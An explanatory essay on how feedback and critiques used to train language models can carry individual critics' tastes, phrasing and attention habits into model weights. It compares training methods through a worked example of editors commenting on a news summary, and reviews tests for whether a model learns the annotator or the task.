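# Should models learn the idiosyncrasies of individual feedback givers?

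## What does a critique say about the answer, and what does it say about the critic?

A language model is a program that generates text. It gets most of its knowledge by learning to predict the next word in a very large collection of documents, but this alone does not make it a good assistant. Developers therefore have people or other models judge its answers, and an algorithm adjusts the model to produce more of what these feedback givers liked. Each judgement depends on the judge as well as the answer. For example, an editor who dislikes long sentences will mark down an answer full of them, whatever its topic. Researchers disagree about whether training should filter out such personal tendencies or teach them to the model.

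### Ratings, comparisons and critiques

*Bridging the Gap*, a 2023 survey of feedback methods by Fernandes, Madaan and colleagues, sorts feedback by its format. An annotator might give a translation a score of 0.7, or pick the better of two attempts to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old. Someone might also write a comment on a summary, such as "Misses the ethical concerns." A free-text comment like this is a critique, and the person or model that writes it is a critic. The term "annotator" covers those who label, rate or compare.

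Scores are easy to use, but people struggle to reduce a complex output to one number. Comparisons are the common choice for training. The core intuition, as Nathan Lambert explains in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, is that telling a good answer from a bad one is much easier than writing a good one. The preferred answer can still be wrong, since it only has to be better than the alternative shown. Annotators often record how strongly they prefer it, but training discards much of that detail. Anthropic's early work used an eight-point scale and then reduced each rating to a win or loss.

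### How comparisons train a model

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Kirk, Bean and colleagues (2023) reviewed 95 articles in *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning* and set out the general recipe. Developers have a pretrained model, often further trained on example answers, write several answers to each prompt, and annotators compare them. The developers then fit a reward model, a second model that predicts how much feedback givers will like an answer. Finally, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. It maximises the average reward minus a penalty for drifting from the starting model.

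Fitting the reward model requires some assumption about how liking turns into choosing. The usual one is a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B))

Here r(A) is the reward of answer A to a given prompt, and sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) converts any number to a probability between 0 and 1. If two answers have equal rewards, the annotator picks each with probability 0.5. A gap of 1 raises the higher-reward answer's chance to about 0.73, and a gap of 3 raises it to about 0.95. Fitting means finding the rewards that make the recorded choices most probable.

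The formula has no term for who is judging. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) starts with annotators who each have their own utility function, then fits one reward function to all their choices together. If one prolific annotator always picks the shorter answer, the fit can only account for that through r, which then scores short answers slightly too high.

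### Four parts of a judgement

To keep track of what goes into r, it helps to write a judgement as a sum:

judgement = quality + shared bias + the giver's idiosyncrasy + momentary noise

Quality is how well the answer does its job. Shared bias is a tendency that most feedback givers have but that does not track quality. Lambert's examples include a preference for flattery, length and certain formatting. An idiosyncrasy is a stable tendency of one feedback giver that others do not share. Momentary noise is the part of a judgment that would change if the same person judged the same answer on another day.

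The psychologist Daniel Kahneman and his co-authors Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein divide the noise in human judgement into three kinds. *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) applies their scheme to Norwegian grant reviews. Level noise is a reviewer's habit of scoring everything high or low. Pattern noise is a reviewer's reaction to particular cases, as when someone is harsher than colleagues on quantitative proposals only. Occasion noise is the variation within one reviewer from day to day. An idiosyncrasy, then, is level noise plus the stable part of pattern noise. A grader who takes a point off everything distorts ratings but not comparisons, since both answers lose the same point. Harshness towards one kind of answer can also distort comparisons between that kind and others.

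Whether a tendency counts as shared bias or as idiosyncrasy depends on who else is giving feedback. Wahid, Fuller and Fuentes (2024), in *Precision in the Face of Noise*, make this point about psychological biases in medicine, which produce a common error if everyone has them and scattered errors if people have them to different degrees. Similarly, a preference for brevity is an idiosyncrasy among critics from varied backgrounds but becomes a shared bias if all the critics are newspaper sub-editors.

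The sum is a simplification that leaves out tendencies shared by a sizeable group. For *Factors in Judgments of Writing Ability* (1961), Diederich, French and Carlton had 53 readers from six fields grade 300 papers by college freshmen. More than half of the variability in grades was random or peculiar to individual readers. In the remainder, they found a core of common agreement and five "schools of thought" about what makes writing good.

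Choices alone cannot separate an answer's quality from a bias that all annotators share. *BA-DPO* (Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi, 2026) extends the Bradley-Terry formula by giving each annotator k a number θ_k, which is added to the reward of any answer with some declared attribute, such as being long. An annotator with θ = 1 who faces two equally good answers, one of them long, picks the long one about 73% of the time. Each θ_k is the sum of an average over all annotators (shared bias) and a personal deviation (idiosyncrasy). Given enough overlap in what the annotators judged, their votes determine the deviations but not the average, because the model predicts the same votes if every θ rises by the same amount and the reward of long answers falls to match. A developer who sees only the choices therefore cannot tell whether long answers are better or everyone overrates them, so someone has to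 bring in outside evidence or decide which to assume.

Momentary noise should average out, but only if it is random. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) raises the possibility that changes in annotators' states during the work distort labels systematically. Some judgements also don't reflect a stable view. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out that an annotator who must rate a routine greeting will do so even if they have no view of it. When the researchers removed the most inconsistent annotators from their data, the majority verdict on what was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts.

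### Preference, attention and phrasing

Feedback givers have three kinds of idiosyncrasies, which have different consequences for training. Some are preferences, such as liking short or formal answers. Others are habits of attention, like always checking the dates and never thinking about tone. The third kind is phrasing, as when one person writes "tighten this" where a colleague would write "could this perhaps be a little shorter?"

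An observer can find it hard to tell a critic's preferences from what the critic pays attention to. Ghafouri and colleagues describe annotators who variously take "helpful" to mean informative, emotionally supportive or actionable. Each annotator may be perfectly consistent, so retesting them would not expose the difference. The researchers would fix the instructions before tailoring a model to each annotator, since the annotators are answering different questions.

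A single comparison reveals little about the answers or the person choosing between them. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) notes that one choice conveys at most one bit of information and doesn't show which feature of the answers decided it. Suppose an annotator picks a short, accurate, formal answer over a long, chatty one with a wrong date. The reason could be the length, the tone or the date. Hundreds of choices by the same person would start to reveal a preference for brevity and, more faintly, a habit of checking dates. They would never reveal how that person phrases criticism, because the annotator only clicks on an answer and writes nothing.

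A critique such as "wrong date, and tighten this" carries information about both the answer and the critic. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2026) measured how recognisable people are from what they write. It used a dataset in which four annotators decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and then explained each decision. One annotator wrote the longest explanations on average; another used the most modal verbs and first-person words. A classifier that saw only such surface features of a single explanation identified its author 50.2% of the time, against 25% for guessing. A different classifier, which used a numerical representation of the label and explanation with much of the subject matter subtracted, reached 56.5%. Averaging that representation over fifty annotations by the same person raised accuracy to 96.4%.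 Picking one author out of four is an easy version of the task, but the results indicate fairly clearly that a single comment is mostly about its subject and that fifty together also describe the critic fairly well.

An inline comment also shows which passage a reviewer noticed, what concerned them and how specific they chose to be. In *Feedback-to-Rubrics*, Yoshida, Kuroki and colleagues (2026) had a language model infer written criteria from such comments and then use them to predict comments on new documents. Across nine tasks, the match with the actual comments rose from 2.90 to 4.93 out of 10. The gains were small on the two tasks with naturally occurring comments (7.98 to 8.71 for essays, 3.00 to 3.42 for research proposals) and largest on tasks where the researchers had built the comments from a known rubric. The inferred criteria may also reflect an organisation's standards rather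 than any one reviewer's.

Critiques reveal more than comparisons about the answer as well as the critic, so they aren't a worse source. In *LILO* (2025), a system that searches for the option a person likes best, one written message per round did as well as or better than several numerical or pairwise labels, though the advantage shrank in later rounds. How much of either kind of information survives depends on the training method. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes methods ranging from those that keep the whole critique to those that reduce it to a single number.

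### Three editors and one summary

Suppose three editors comment on a model's summary of a newspaper article. The article reports that in March a town council voted seven to four to close a bridge for repairs until October. The summary reads: "In May the council voted to close the Mill Street bridge until October. This is clearly the right decision for the town."

- Anna: "The vote was in March. Tighten this."
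- Ben: "Good firm ending. One sentence would be plenty."
- Carla: "I like how assured this is. Could the opening perhaps be a little warmer?"

Readers who want to sort these remarks into the four components before reading on will need some facts that are not in the comments. Anna checks every date she sees and writes "tighten this" even on two-line captions. Ben wants one sentence from every summary. Most editors at the paper like a confident ending. When Carla sees the same summary again a week later, she has no complaint about the opening.

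| Remark | Where it belongs | What settles it |
|---|---|---|
| Anna: the vote was in March | Quality, found through her attention | The article |
| Anna: "Tighten this" | Idiosyncrasy of phrasing | She writes it on short texts too |
| Ben: one sentence would be plenty | Idiosyncrasy of preference | His other comments, and his colleagues' |
| Ben and Carla: praise for the ending | Shared bias | The article, which contains no such verdict |
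| Carla: a warmer opening | Momentary noise | Her silence a week later |
| Carla: "Could … perhaps" | Idiosyncrasy of phrasing | Her other comments |

Anna's correction is hard to classify because it is true, and any editor who checked would agree, but only Anna checked. Her idiosyncrasy determined which fault she reported, but it didn't make her report less accurate. Her silence about the ending is also ambiguous, since she may have approved of it or never considered it. Two of the three editors praised the ending, even though the model had invented an opinion there and four councillors had voted the other way. Following the majority of editors would have kept the invented opinion and discarded Anna's correction of the date.

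### Poems and proofs

The example was easy because we could check the date against the article. Some tasks allow more of this checking than others. If a proof fails to establish its theorem, a reader who likes it anyway has made a mistake. Whether the proof is elegant or long-winded is still partly a matter of taste, but elegance doesn't make up for an error. With a poem, there may be nothing to check. *Noise is an underrecognized problem in medical decision making* distinguishes predictive judgements, which aim at a true value even if nobody can verify it, from evaluative ones, which may have no such value to aim at.

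For the poem, "quality" has to mean something else, perhaps what most readers enjoy, what practised readers admire, or what the person who asked for the poem wanted. Each choice draws the line between quality and idiosyncrasy in a different place. One person's dislike of rhyme is noise when the standard is what most readers enjoy, but it may be what matters most if that person asked for the poem. Kirk and colleagues complain that many articles aim for "high-quality" text without addressing whether people agree on what that is. Most requests to a language model fall between the two cases. For example, a summary may include a date that can be checked, while how long it should be is debatable.

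### Contamination, or the thing to be learned

On one view, annotators' personal quirks contaminate the signal. The person who reads an answer did not choose the annotator and has no reason to want an answer shaped by that annotator's pet hates. Hesselberg and colleagues compare low agreement to a thermometer whose readings, taken moments apart, differ by 3 °C, and which nobody could trust, however good the reason for the variation. If which answer wins depends on who happened to be on shift, then training depends partly on chance, so it makes sense to estimate the quirks and remove them.

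The opposing view is that alignment exists to serve these preferences. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a detailed answer that one user prefers and another finds too verbose. Neither user is mistaken, and Chen and colleagues likewise treat differing annotations as valid alternatives rather than errors around one right answer. Removing both preferences leaves an answer of middling length that may suit nobody, and calling the result "quality" hides the fact that someone chose it. It also helps when reviewers notice different things, as when only Anna catches the wrong date. Hesselberg and colleagues grant that very high agreement can mean reviewers are too alike to catch what the others miss.

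Much of the dispute depends on which idiosyncrasy is at issue and whose it is. Few people would argue that a model should serve Anna's fondness for the words "tighten this", but a model that writes summaries for Ben should probably learn his taste for single sentences. Feedback givers, however, are often not the users. Kirk and colleagues found that almost all the articles they reviewed relied on crowdworkers, and Lambert describes professional workforces producing the data for the most popular models. The argument for respecting people's preferences is strong when Ben will read the summary himself, and much weaker when he is paid to judge summaries for strangers.

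## How do a critic's habits get into a model's weights?

A critique typed into a chat changes only the answers in that conversation. Training changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it answers everyone. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* uses this difference to distinguish between methods in which a model only reads critiques and methods in which it learns from them through training. With the second kind, a critic's taste may shape the answers given to people who have never heard of that critic.

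Following one comment through the main training methods makes it easier to see how a critic's habits reach the weights. Suppose a fourth editor, Dan, reads the summary of the bridge story and writes, "The vote was in March. One sentence is enough. Sharpen it up!" The first remark comes from a habit of attention, since Dan checks dates. The second reflects his preference for one-sentence summaries. The third is only phrasing, since he ends every comment that way and means nothing by it.

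### Fine-tuning on refinements

The earliest and simplest of these methods comes from *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (Scheurer, Campos and colleagues, 2022). The researchers had a model summarize 100 Reddit posts and wrote a critique of each summary themselves. The model then produced 20 refinements of each summary, new versions that were supposed to take the critique into account. For each post, the researchers kept the refinement that best matched the critique and fine-tuned GPT-3 on it, adjusting the weights to make that text more probable given the post. They left the critique out of this last step.

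In Dan's case, the chosen refinement might read, "In March the council voted to close the Mill Street bridge until October." The date is now right, and the summary is one sentence long. That left no room for the invented opinion, so it is gone too, although Dan never mentioned it. Fine-tuning makes the whole text more probable. Nothing in the data marks the date as a correction and the length as Dan's taste, so the model learns both as features of a good summary. Dan means nothing by "Sharpen it up!", but nothing in the feedback shows that, so the refining model may choose blunter verbs, and his habit of phrasing would then change the content of the summaries.

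Refinements follow critics fairly closely. In the 2022 experiment, 72% of the selected refinements included at least one point from the critique, compared with 15% when the model rewrote its draft without seeing a critique.

The selection step gives the critic a second way in. The 2022 selector used embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. With e(f) for the embedding of the critique and e(y′) for that of a refinement, it picked the refinement with the highest

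similarity(f, y′) = e(f) · e(y′) / (‖e(f)‖ ‖e(y′)‖)

This is the cosine of the angle between the two lists, which equals 1 when they point the same way. The researchers chose it because critiques often describe what the improved text should look like.

Whether the embedding selector worked turned out to depend on who wrote the critiques. For *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (Scheurer, Campos and colleagues, 2023), hired annotators critiqued 5,000 summaries, each describing the most important shortcoming in their own words. Human evaluators preferred the selector's chosen refinement to a random one 48.3% of the time, which is no better than chance. The researchers attribute this to having written the earlier critiques themselves, whereas the hired annotators wrote in much more varied ways. No one had noticed that the selector relied on its first critics' habit of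 writing feedback like "mention the dog", which resembles the summary it asks for, rather than "too long", which doesn't.

Its replacement asks a language model whether the new text incorporates the feedback, yes or no, and scores each refinement by

R = p(Yes) / (p(Yes) + p(No))

If the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.6 and "No" 0.2, the score is 0.75. With scores averaged over five wordings of the question, this selector beat a random choice 56% of the time. Choosing the longest refinement did better, at 65%. Perhaps longer summaries covered more of the post, or the evaluators shared a bias towards length.

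Both selectors measure how closely a refinement follows the critic's feedback. If Dan had misread the article and asked for "April", the refinement with the wrong month would have scored best.

The mathematics of the 2023 paper shows what went missing. Ideally the model would learn from texts in proportion to their quality. Nobody can sample from that distribution directly, so the method samples from the drafting and refining process instead. Write x for the prompt, y for the draft, f for the critique and π for the probabilities that a model assigns. The process then produces a refinement y′ with probability

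q(y′ | x) = Σ π(y′ | x, y, f) · p(f | x, y) · π(y | x)

where the sum runs over all possible drafts and critiques. The critic is the middle factor, p(f | x, y), the probability of this comment on this draft. A standard correction would divide each refinement's weight by q, so that texts which are common only because critics keep asking for them would count for less. Since q can't be calculated, Scheurer and colleagues treated it as constant, on the assumption that good human feedback had made all the samples equally good. That assumption removes the one term that would have discounted Dan's taste.

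### Adding a reward

A newer method brings in a separate judgement of whether the refinement is any good. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, start from the observation that critiques are available during training but usually not afterwards, when users want a good answer first time. Their self-distillation method therefore trains the first attempt towards the refinement. The model answers, a critic comments, the model tries again, and a reward R(x, y′) between 0 and 1 scores the second attempt against the original prompt. The weights then move by an amount proportional to

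(R(x, y′) − b) · ∇ log π(y′ | x)

The second factor is the change in the weights that makes y′ more likely as a first answer. The number b is the average reward of the first attempts. If that average is 0.4, the change is multiplied by +0.6 for a correct refinement and by −0.4 for an incorrect one. A refinement that is wrong because it followed the critic therefore becomes less likely, which the earlier method could not ensure.

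The choice of b matters. If the researchers had compared each refinement with the average refinement, good critiques would often have left the model with nothing to learn. With eight refinements that are each 95% likely to be correct, all eight are correct about 66% of the time. Each one then equals the average, so the model learns nothing from them.

The reward filters out mistakes but not the critic's taste. Suppose a model usually gets a problem wrong, but writes short and long proofs equally often when it succeeds. After a critic who likes brevity comments on a failed attempt, 90% of the correct refinements are short. The full correction multiplies each update by π(y′ | x) / π(y′ | x, y, f), the refinement's probability without the critique divided by its probability with it. Ignoring any change in how often the model succeeds, short proofs get a total weight of 0.9 × (0.5/0.9) = 0.5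 and long ones get 0.1 × (0.5/0.1) = 0.5, so the critic's taste cancels out. Without the correction, the weights are 0.9 and 0.1, and the model learns to write short proofs.

Song and colleagues tried the correction in several forms and dropped it because it made training unstable. For whole answers to competition mathematics problems, the logarithm of the ratio averaged about 142, so the ratios were useless as weights. They describe the remaining bias as mild compared with the instability. It may well be mild for accuracy, which is what they measured in mathematics, but it is also how a critic's style can enter a rewarded answer.

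The critic's wording is less likely to get into the weights, because the prompt for the second attempt forbids any mention of the critique or the revision. The model therefore shouldn't learn to open its answers with "Having reconsidered the date".

### A teacher at every token

Some methods skip the rewriting. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) has the model reread its own draft with the feedback in view. Robert and Qader (2026), in *One Symptom, Three Levers*, set out the steps for this family of methods. The copy that sees the feedback is the teacher, and the copy that sees only the prompt is the student. At each token, a word or piece of a word, both calculate probabilities for what should come next. Training then changes the student's score for each possible token v in proportion to

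p_teacher(v) − p_student(v)

Suppose that after the word "In" the student gives "May" a probability of 0.7 and "March" 0.2. The teacher, which has Dan's comment in its context, gives "May" 0.05 and "March" 0.9. Training pushes "March" up by 0.7 units and "May" down by 0.65. The teacher also gives a high probability to ending the summary after the first sentence, because Dan said that one sentence is enough, so the student learns to stop there.

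The feedback in the original method consists of error messages, the output of an automatic checker or a judge's assessment. A comment full of personal taste would be used in the same way, and no separate reward would check how the teacher interpreted it. Robert and Qader warn that a student trained this way may come to rely on information it won't have later. With critiques, that information includes who will judge the answer, so the student can at best guess what its past critics would have wanted.

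How much a remark changes a model's behaviour probably depends on how specific it is. *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation* (Kara and Ersoy, 2026) compared kinds of feedback for a model that solves problems. When the critique went through the solution step by step, training changed only the tokens where the reasoning failed. "The vote was in March" is a similarly specific correction that affects one word, while "One sentence is enough" applies at every point where the model might have kept writing. If the finding holds outside reasoning tasks, a general remark about taste would change more of the model's behaviour than a precise correction.

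### Learning to predict the critic

In all the methods so far, the critique influences what the model learns to write but is never itself the thing to be written. Song and colleagues have a second method, feedback modelling, that makes it so. Alongside the usual reward, the model has to predict the critique from the prompt and the answer. The added loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce, is

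−log π(f | x, y)

For a critique of several tokens, the loss is the sum of −log π over all the tokens, whether they belong to a diagnosis or a mannerism, with each predicted from those before it. If the model at first gives "Sharpen it up!" a probability of 0.01, the phrase adds 4.6 to the loss. Once the model has learned that Dan always signs off this way and gives it a probability of 0.9, the phrase adds only 0.1. The sign-off is the least informative part of the comment but the easiest to learn, because it is the same every time, whereas predicting the remark about March requires the model to compare the summary with the article.

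The researchers' own critic was a large language model that they instructed to end each critique of a mathematics or logic answer with a fixed sentence giving the verdict. The model in training therefore learned that sentence along with the diagnoses.

The model won't necessarily start putting "Sharpen it up!" in summaries, because a special prompt elicits the predicted critiques and ordinary requests don't use it. But the habits can still reach its answers if developers have the trained model criticise and revise its own drafts, which brings back both Dan's attention to dates and his dislike of second sentences. They can also carry over unintentionally, because the same weights produce both critiques and answers.

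Song and colleagues analyse this second route for an idealised model at the start of training. The squared distance that the model's internal representation moves has two parts. One comes from variation between critiques and grows in proportion to the number of updates. The other comes from any systematic gap between what the critic writes and what the model predicts, and it grows with the square of that number. After 100 updates, the first part is 100 times its size after one update, and the second is 10,000 times. A critic's stable habits would contribute to the second part until the model learned them, while day-to-day noise would contribute to the first. The analysis doesn't establish whether this movement makes the model's answers better or worse.

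### Answers that would draw a given critique

Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, turn the order round. Their model reads the critique first and learns to produce the answer that drew it. The training data include bad answers with harsh critiques as well as good answers with kind ones. The ideal result, which they call a feedback-conditional policy, follows from Bayes' rule:

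π(y | x, f) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · p(f | x, y)

Here π_ref is the model that wrote the training answers, and p(f | x, y) is the probability that answer y receives critique f. To use the trained model, a user writes the praise they want, and the model writes an answer likely to receive it.

Suppose the reference model writes a short accurate summary 20% of the time, a long accurate one 30% and a long inaccurate one 50%. Dan would comment "Spot on, nice and short" on these with probabilities of 0.6, 0.05 and 0.01, respectively. Multiplying each summary's probability by the probability of the comment gives 0.12, 0.015 and 0.005, which add up to 0.14. When asked for a summary that would earn this comment, the model writes the short accurate kind 0.12/0.14 of the time, or about 86%. Dan's habits as a critic affect this result only through the comment probabilities, which reflect what he likes, what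 he bothers to mention and the words he uses for it.

A model trained like this produces the kind of answer that would have provoked the critic's comment, rather than the answer the critic wanted. When Luo and colleagues asked for mathematics answers that would draw the critique "Correct and clear, though slightly verbose with superfluous code", 74.3% of the answers contained code, compared with 22.7% under a purely favourable critique. A method based on refinements would have removed the code.

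In a second stage, the model writes answers conditioned on favourable critiques, a critic comments on those answers, and the model trains on the new comments. This loop can amplify a single preference. Some of the favourable critiques praised conciseness, so the model wrote concisely, the critic approved, and the next round of training made the answers shorter still. Removing the remarks about length from the pool of favourable critiques stopped the answers from getting shorter.

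*The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* points out that keeping the critique in view also risks teaching models to follow even incorrect critiques.

### Turning critiques into scores

The remaining methods compress the critique before the answering model learns from it. A developer can turn Dan's comment into a low score for the draft, or into a comparison in which the one-sentence version beats the original. Either way, his phrasing and reasons are lost. In an example from Luo and colleagues, a redundant but correct answer and a compact answer full of typos might both receive 0.8. The scores and comparisons still reflect Dan's preference for short summaries, but no comment remains to show where the reward model learned it.

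A developer can also filter critiques before compressing them. In *RLBFF*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) used a language model to convert written critiques into principles with yes-or-no answers, such as "accuracy of information: no". They kept a principle only if every other annotator who had commented on the same response raised a similar one. This cut about 1.2 million principles to roughly 100,000, which they used to train reward models. They chose to lose some correct principles in return for fewer mistaken ones.

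The filter would remove Dan's taste for single sentences unless his colleagues shared it. Like a majority vote among the editors, it could also discard the correct date and keep praise for a confident ending. Checking for agreement is a good way to detect idiosyncrasies, but it can't detect shared biases.

Critics' phrasing can also affect the principles drawn from their critiques. All the critiques in the dataset began with "The response is … helpful", which produced a "helpfulness" principle that made up 4.5% of the total. Wang, Zeng and colleagues had to delete it separately.

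Other researchers use critiques to train the reward model's attention. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, work with a reward model that writes a critique of two answers before it picks one. Such models often make the right choice for poor reasons. The researchers therefore pay the reward model as follows:

- 0 if it picks the wrong answer
- 1 if it picks the right answer
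- 1 + λ if it picks the right answer and its main arguments match those in a human's critique

The bonus λ is between 0 and 1. The match is an F1 score, which combines the share of the model's arguments the human also made with the share of the human's arguments the model found. The score has to exceed 0.5.

Suppose Dan's two arguments are the date and the length. A reward model that outputs the same two arguments scores 1 and gets the bonus. One that outputs the date and the invented opinion shares half its arguments with Dan, so it scores exactly 0.5 and gets no bonus, although the invented opinion is a worse fault than a second sentence. The method also uses another language model to discard nitpicks, so the bonus can depend on which of Dan's remarks that model classifies as trivial. If it discards his complaint about length, the second reward model's score rises to 0.67 and it earns the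 bonus.

Human critiques are expensive, so Wang, Wang and colleagues also train an auxiliary model to predict this reward for examples without critiques. A few critics' sense of what is worth mentioning can therefore influence training on many more examples than they read.

The table follows Dan's three remarks through each method.

| Method | "The vote was in March" (attention) | "One sentence is enough" (preference) | "Sharpen it up!" (phrasing) |
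|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on refinements | Passed on through the corrected text | Passed on | Passed on only if the refining model acts on it |
| Self-distillation with a reward | Passed on, more reliably if the reward covers dates | Passed on unless the reward penalises it | Mostly filtered out |
| Token-level self-distillation | Passed on at the date | Passed on wherever the text could continue | Passed on only if it changes the teacher's predictions |
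| Feedback modelling | Passed on as a criticism to make | Passed on as a criticism to make | Passed on word for word |
| Feedback-conditional policy | Passed on as part of what earns a comment | Passed on as part of what earns a comment | Passed on as a cue |
| Scores or comparisons | Mixed with everything else | Emerges over many judgements | Filtered out |
| Principles that all annotators raised | Filtered out unless the others checked | Filtered out unless the others agree | Filtered out, apart from stock phrases |
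| Matching human arguments | Passed on to the reward model | Passed on unless discarded as a nitpick | Filtered out |

### Who writes most

Dan is rarely the only critic, and none of these methods tells the model who wrote which comment. Take a critique at random from the data on some prompt x and answer y. The chance that critic a wrote it is w_a, that critic's share of the data. If a did write it, the chance of these particular words is p(f | x, y, a). Adding up over all the critics gives the distribution that the model sees:

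p(f | x, y) = Σ_a w_a · p(f | x, y, a)

The model therefore learns from a mixture of critics, weighted by how many critiques each one wrote. Suppose Dan supplies 60% of the critiques, Anna 30% and Carla 10%. Dan asks for a single sentence in 90% of his critiques, Anna in 10% of hers and Carla never. The request appears in 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0 = 57% of all critiques. If the three had written equal numbers, it would appear in about 33%.

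In feedback modelling, the expected loss is lowest when the model's predictions equal p(f | x, y), so a perfect learner generates feedback asking for one sentence 57% of the time. Fine-tuning on refinements has a similar effect. If the refinements do what the critics ask, and hardly any are one sentence long otherwise, about 57% of them will be one sentence long. A developer who then sets the model to give its most probable output may get one-sentence summaries nearly every time, because the critic who prefers them wrote the most feedback.

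The formula uses the same share for each critic on every prompt, which is right only if critics receive their work at random. If Dan handles all the council stories, his share is 100% for those prompts and zero for all others. The model could then learn that council stories call for one sentence, and anyone reading its output would take this for a sensible convention of the genre.

When a language model does the criticising, all the criticism often comes from a single model. Song and colleagues got all of theirs from one model, and Luo and colleagues got all of theirs from another.

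The feedback-conditional policy is a partial exception to the rule that the busiest critic wins. Putting the mixture into its formula gives

π(y | x, f) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · Σ_a w_a · p(f | x, y, a)

Suppose f ends with "Sharpen it up!" and only Dan writes that. Every other critic's term is then zero. Dan's share multiplies the probability of every possible answer equally, so it cancels when the probabilities are scaled to add up to 1. The model should therefore write for Dan alone, whether he supplied 60% of the critiques or 2%. In practice, 2% may be too few examples for the model to learn this well. Given a bland request such as "Good summary", the model would go back to writing for a mixture of critics.

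### What an outside check can stop

The strongest protection against learning a critic's habits is a judgement that doesn't come from the critic. The simplest way to use one is to discard refinements that fail a test, which also gives more influence to critics whose comments help more often. Suppose Dan writes 60% of the critiques, Anna 30% and Carla 10%, and their comments lead to a correct refinement 20%, 60% and 30% of the time, respectively. Multiplying each critic's share by their success rate gives 0.12, 0.18 and 0.03. Anna therefore accounts for 55% of the surviving refinements and Dan for 36%, although he wrote twice as many critiques.

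*MulFeRL* (Li, Li et al., 2026) restricts the critic much further. The model makes several attempts at a mathematics problem, and an automatic checker marks each one right or wrong. The critic comments only if every attempt fails. The model then tries again with the comment inserted into its reasoning. Training excludes the inserted words, so the model never learns to write them. If the new attempts all fail too, even after further rounds of comments, the weights don't change.

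If only some of the new attempts are right, the method compares them with the new attempts that are wrong. All of them followed the same comment, so a preference that the critic imposed on every attempt cannot explain why some succeeded. If all the new attempts are right, the method has to compare them with the earlier failures, and the two groups differ in everything that the comment changed. For example, if the critic had also demanded brevity, the correct answers would be shorter than the failed ones. The model could then learn to be brief as well as correct, although the checker had approved only the correctness.

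A correctness check stops a critic from teaching errors, but it doesn't filter out preferences that leave the answer correct. The more correct answers a task allows, the more the critic's preferences can decide. They can decide very little in arithmetic, but in a news summary they can decide length, tone and choice of detail.

For a poem or a short story, even the "independent" reward may have to come from another judge. Song and colleagues used an answer key to score mathematics, but when they trained a model to write stories, the scores came from a language model, which has preferences of its own. If the critic likes short stories and the judge likes long ones, the reward will replace the critic's taste with the judge's. If they both like short stories, the judge's score will look like confirmation of the critic's taste. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* identifies the quality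 of this filter as a bottleneck and warns that systematic biases may grow when one model both writes and judges.

Human judges can have the same problem. In the 2023 summarisation data, one crowdworker compared two summaries of a post, criticised a third and wrote an ideal version. Scheurer and colleagues used a reward model trained on the comparisons to help select among the outputs of a model trained on the critiques. But both signals came from the same people. Someone who wanted shorter summaries could ask for them in a critique and then vote for them in a comparison, and the second judgement would seem to support the first.

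## Does a model trained on feedback learn the person or the quality?

Suppose a model is trained on Dan's comments, and Dan prefers its new summaries to the old ones. The summaries may have improved, or the model may have learned Dan's personal tastes. Dan would approve in either case, so researchers need other evidence to tell which happened.

### Three tests

A researcher can add the identity of each judge to a model's input and see whether its predictions improve. If they do, the judgements depend on the judge in some way that the model couldn't infer from the answers alone. A researcher can also train a classifier to identify the author of a piece of writing from the text alone. If this works, any model trained on that writing could pick up the author's habits.

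Neither result shows that a model learned one person's idiosyncrasies. A held-out-critic test, in which people who supplied none of the training data judge the trained model's output, comes closer. Dan's verdict on the new summaries reflects their quality, the biases he shares with most people and his own idiosyncrasies. The strangers' verdict also reflects quality and shared biases, but their idiosyncrasies differ from Dan's and should roughly cancel out if there are enough strangers.

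Suppose Dan prefers the new summaries 75% of the time and the strangers prefer them 60% of the time. The 15-point gap suggests that the model learned some of Dan's taste. The strangers' figure is still above 50%, so the model also learned something that appeals to other people. That could be quality or a shared bias, and the test doesn't show which.

Careless judges can produce a similar gap. Strangers who shared all of Dan's opinions but picked at random half the time would prefer the new summaries 0.5 × 75% + 0.5 × 50% = 62.5% of the time.

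### Questions that give away their authors

In *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) ran all three tests on datasets for language understanding. Crowdworkers wrote the examples, so like critics they left traces of their habits in free text. For OpenBookQA, 84 workers wrote 5,457 multiple-choice questions about scientific facts, and for CommonsenseQA, 132 workers wrote 11,096 questions about everyday knowledge. For MNLI, 380 workers wrote about 400,000 sentences, each of which follows from a given sentence, contradicts it or does neither.

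In the two question sets, a few people did most of the writing. One worker wrote 24% of OpenBookQA, and the five busiest wrote about 70% of CommonsenseQA. The researchers trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, with these results:

| Dataset | Accuracy without the writer's ID | Accuracy with it | Recognition of the busiest writers (F1) | Change in accuracy on unseen writers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
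| OpenBookQA | 52.2% | 56.4% | 0.8 for the busiest | −23 to −12 points |
| CommonsenseQA | 53.6% | 55.3% | 0.76 to 0.91 | −10 to +7 points |
| MNLI | 82.9% | 84.5% | Below 0.5 | −5 to +3 points |

Giving the model the writer's ID raised accuracy on all three datasets, although the rise on CommonsenseQA could be due to chance (p = 0.12). In the recognition test, a classifier attributed each example to one of the five busiest workers or to "other". It did very well on CommonsenseQA and poorly on MNLI.

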